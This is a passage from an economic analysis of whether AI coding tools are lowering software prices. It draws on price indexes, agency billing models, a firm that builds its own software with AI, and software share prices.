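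The rest may include improvements that the method counts as price increases. BLS compares the price of the same product from month to month. When programs came in boxes, shops discounted the old version as the new one arrived, and the discount reflected some of the improvement. With a subscription, no old version stays on sale. If the maker adds an AI feature and charges more, the index can record the whole increase as inflation, even though the customer gets a better product and uses more computing power.

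To see how much this could matter, Barbarino and colleagues assumed that some of the average 39% improvement on AI benchmarks over the same months had reached consumer software. They also removed the effect of storage. The annual rate drops from 73% to 22% if a quarter of the improvement counts, and to about 1% if half does. These are scenarios, because no one knows how much a model that is better at mathematics improves a photo editor.

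Some of the increase was probably real, because cloud software competes with AI for space in data centres. By June the index was 17% higher than a year earlier, a record, according to Charles Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (2026). BEA, which had used the BLS index for its consumer figures, announced that it would replace it from 30 September. The new index adds prices for games and hosting services, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). It should more closely match what BEA counts as software, but the announcement mentions no adjustment for AI features.

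### Contract work and subscriptions

When a client hires a software agency, the billing method determines who benefits first from faster work. Suppose a project takes 500 hours at $100 an hour, or $50,000, and AI halves the hours. Under hourly billing, the client pays $25,000. Under a fixed price, the client still pays $50,000, and the agency keeps the $25,000 difference, minus what it spends on AI tokens, until a competitor offers to do the job for less.

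Agencies that bill by the hour earn less when the same work takes fewer hours, so they have a reason to change how they charge. Schmalbach, a developer who sells a coding tool, reports in *If Software Gets 90 Percent Cheaper, Who Captures the Savings?* that Globant, a large contractor, has moved to subscriptions based on use, and that Grid Dynamics sells credits that cover both its engineers and its software. He expects agencies to keep the savings where clients can't bargain prices down. He gives no before-and-after prices for either company, so his prediction remains a plausible argument about incentives.

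The official price series closest to contract programming covers IT support and consulting, which is largely people's time. It does not show that time getting cheaper, but its April figures differ widely between releases. The figures BLS released in June 2026 showed prices falling 1.4% in April, while those released in July, for a narrower group within the same category, showed a 14% jump that month. A discrepancy this large also makes the rise since April weak evidence.

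Sellers of ready-made business software have been adding charges for AI. Schmalbach cites the consultancy BCG's finding that 68% of software companies charge extra for AI features or reserve them for their most expensive plans. The 7.8% rise in application software prices is consistent with these charges. However, Barbarino and colleagues point out that producer prices for software also rose early in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rise may be seasonal.

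### Building instead of buying

A company can also avoid the seller's price by making its own software. Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What’s Left To Sell?* describes an unnamed consumer electronics manufacturer in Hong Kong with 70 employees. Its managing director is replacing all the business software it rents, including the systems for orders, staff records, customers and support.

For the staff system, the HR manager spent two hours telling Claude how she handles attendance, leave and new employees. Claude turned the interview into requirements and a list of tasks for Codex, and a working system was ready 48 hours later. The director never reads the code. He says he is saving tens of thousands of dollars a month in subscriptions and transaction fees, and values the speed even more, because the tools match the way his company works.

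The visible cost is small. He pays for three Claude Max subscriptions and one for Codex, which would come to $800 a month at $200 each. But he uses 250 million tokens a day, about as many as 72 of the 50-step jobs described earlier. That usage would cost roughly $3,800 a month at Opus 5.5's list prices, so the case looks cheaper partly because subscriptions cost less than paying by the token.

Forrester doesn't report the director's time, the cost of moving the data, or spending on security and repairs. If the saving is $20,000 a month, the lowest figure that fits "tens of thousands", it would cover $3,800 of tokens and leave enough for one and a half developers at $10,000 each. A small firm could maintain a handful of internal tools with that. But nobody at the firm knows the code, and an error in the payroll or a leak of staff records could use up many months' savings.

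The projects with more complete published costs don't show whether software has become cheaper for buyers. Two of them copied free software, Next.js and GCC, so they saved no licence fees.

Forrester thinks few organisations understand their own work well enough to follow this example. It expects the most pressure on programs that simply pass a task from one person to the next, and less on products such as Workday's personnel software, which has to satisfy auditors in 30 jurisdictions.

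### The fall in software shares

Siew shows that a fund made up mostly of subscription software companies fell well behind the S&P 500 in the three months to early March 2026. Investors sold shares in Salesforce, Asana and DocuSign, among others. Siew attributes the sales to fear that any software product could now be copied cheaply.

Salesforce's revenue grew 10% in the financial year 2026, after 9% the year before. Sales of its AI agents had reached an annual rate of $800 million, 2.7 times the previous year's. That increase of about $500 million was some 13% of the company's growth, so without it revenue would have grown by a little under 9%. Older products were therefore still growing, but slightly more slowly.

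A company's share price can fall while its sales are strong because the price reflects the profits investors expect many years ahead. Suppose a company earns $100 a year and investors want a return of 10%. If they expect the profit to last forever, the company is worth $1,000. If they expect AI to eliminate the profit after ten years, the company is worth about $614, or 39% less, even though it would still earn $100 a year until then.

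Early evidence on buyers' behaviour gives little support to the fear of an early collapse. US companies' investment in software rose from an annual rate of $710 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $782 billion a year later, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment*. In the first quarter of 2026, as software companies' shares fell, the quantity of software investment rose 5.1%, according to BEA's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*, while the price fell about 3.1%, so spending grew by nearly 2%. BLS's price index for all software publishers rose slightly between January and May, so sellers had not begun a general price war. The BEA figures are a better measure of software as a whole than of vendors' sales, because they include software that companies write for themselves. A company that cancels a subscription and builds its own tool can therefore add to the total.

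The quantity of software was 13.8% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and its price was 3.6% lower. If the lower price were the only cause, the elasticity of demand would be about 3.5, more than twice the highest value in the earlier example of latent demand. General growth and the rush to invest in AI probably explain much of the increase in quantity.

### Who keeps the savings

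An ordinary software company could pass some of its average gain from AI agents on to customers, but the cost of the AI can exceed that gain. In the Harvard study, firms resolved about 13.7% more issues after adopting agents. For a developer who costs $10,000 a month, the extra work would have cost $1,370 before. If the AI supplier charges $200, about 15% of this, the employer has $1,170 left to keep, pass on to customers or pay to its staff. If the developer uses $1,500 of tokens, the limit at Uber, the AI costs more than the entire gain.

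Developers' bargaining power depends on whether companies still need their time. The Harvard researchers found almost no change in firms' total employment and a shift in work from coding to review. That suggests human attention is still scarce, though it doesn't show what developers earn.

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, look for AI's effect on pay and prices across the US economy by comparing the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest, before and after 2022. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-heavy industries grew about 2% a year more slowly than the paper's model predicted. That would suggest customers were getting some of the benefit, but Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI was the cause. Those years also came before coding agents, and inflation was unusual. Labour's share of costs fell by 1.2 percentage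 points in the AI-heavy industries and by 1.1 points in the rest.

Buyers who no longer need a seller have gained most clearly. The Hong Kong manufacturer saves almost all of what it used to spend on subscriptions, not counting the costs that Forrester leaves out. Paul Ford would once have charged $350,000 for a data job that he can now do himself on a $200 subscription. Because nobody bought or sold the work, the saving will not appear in any price index.
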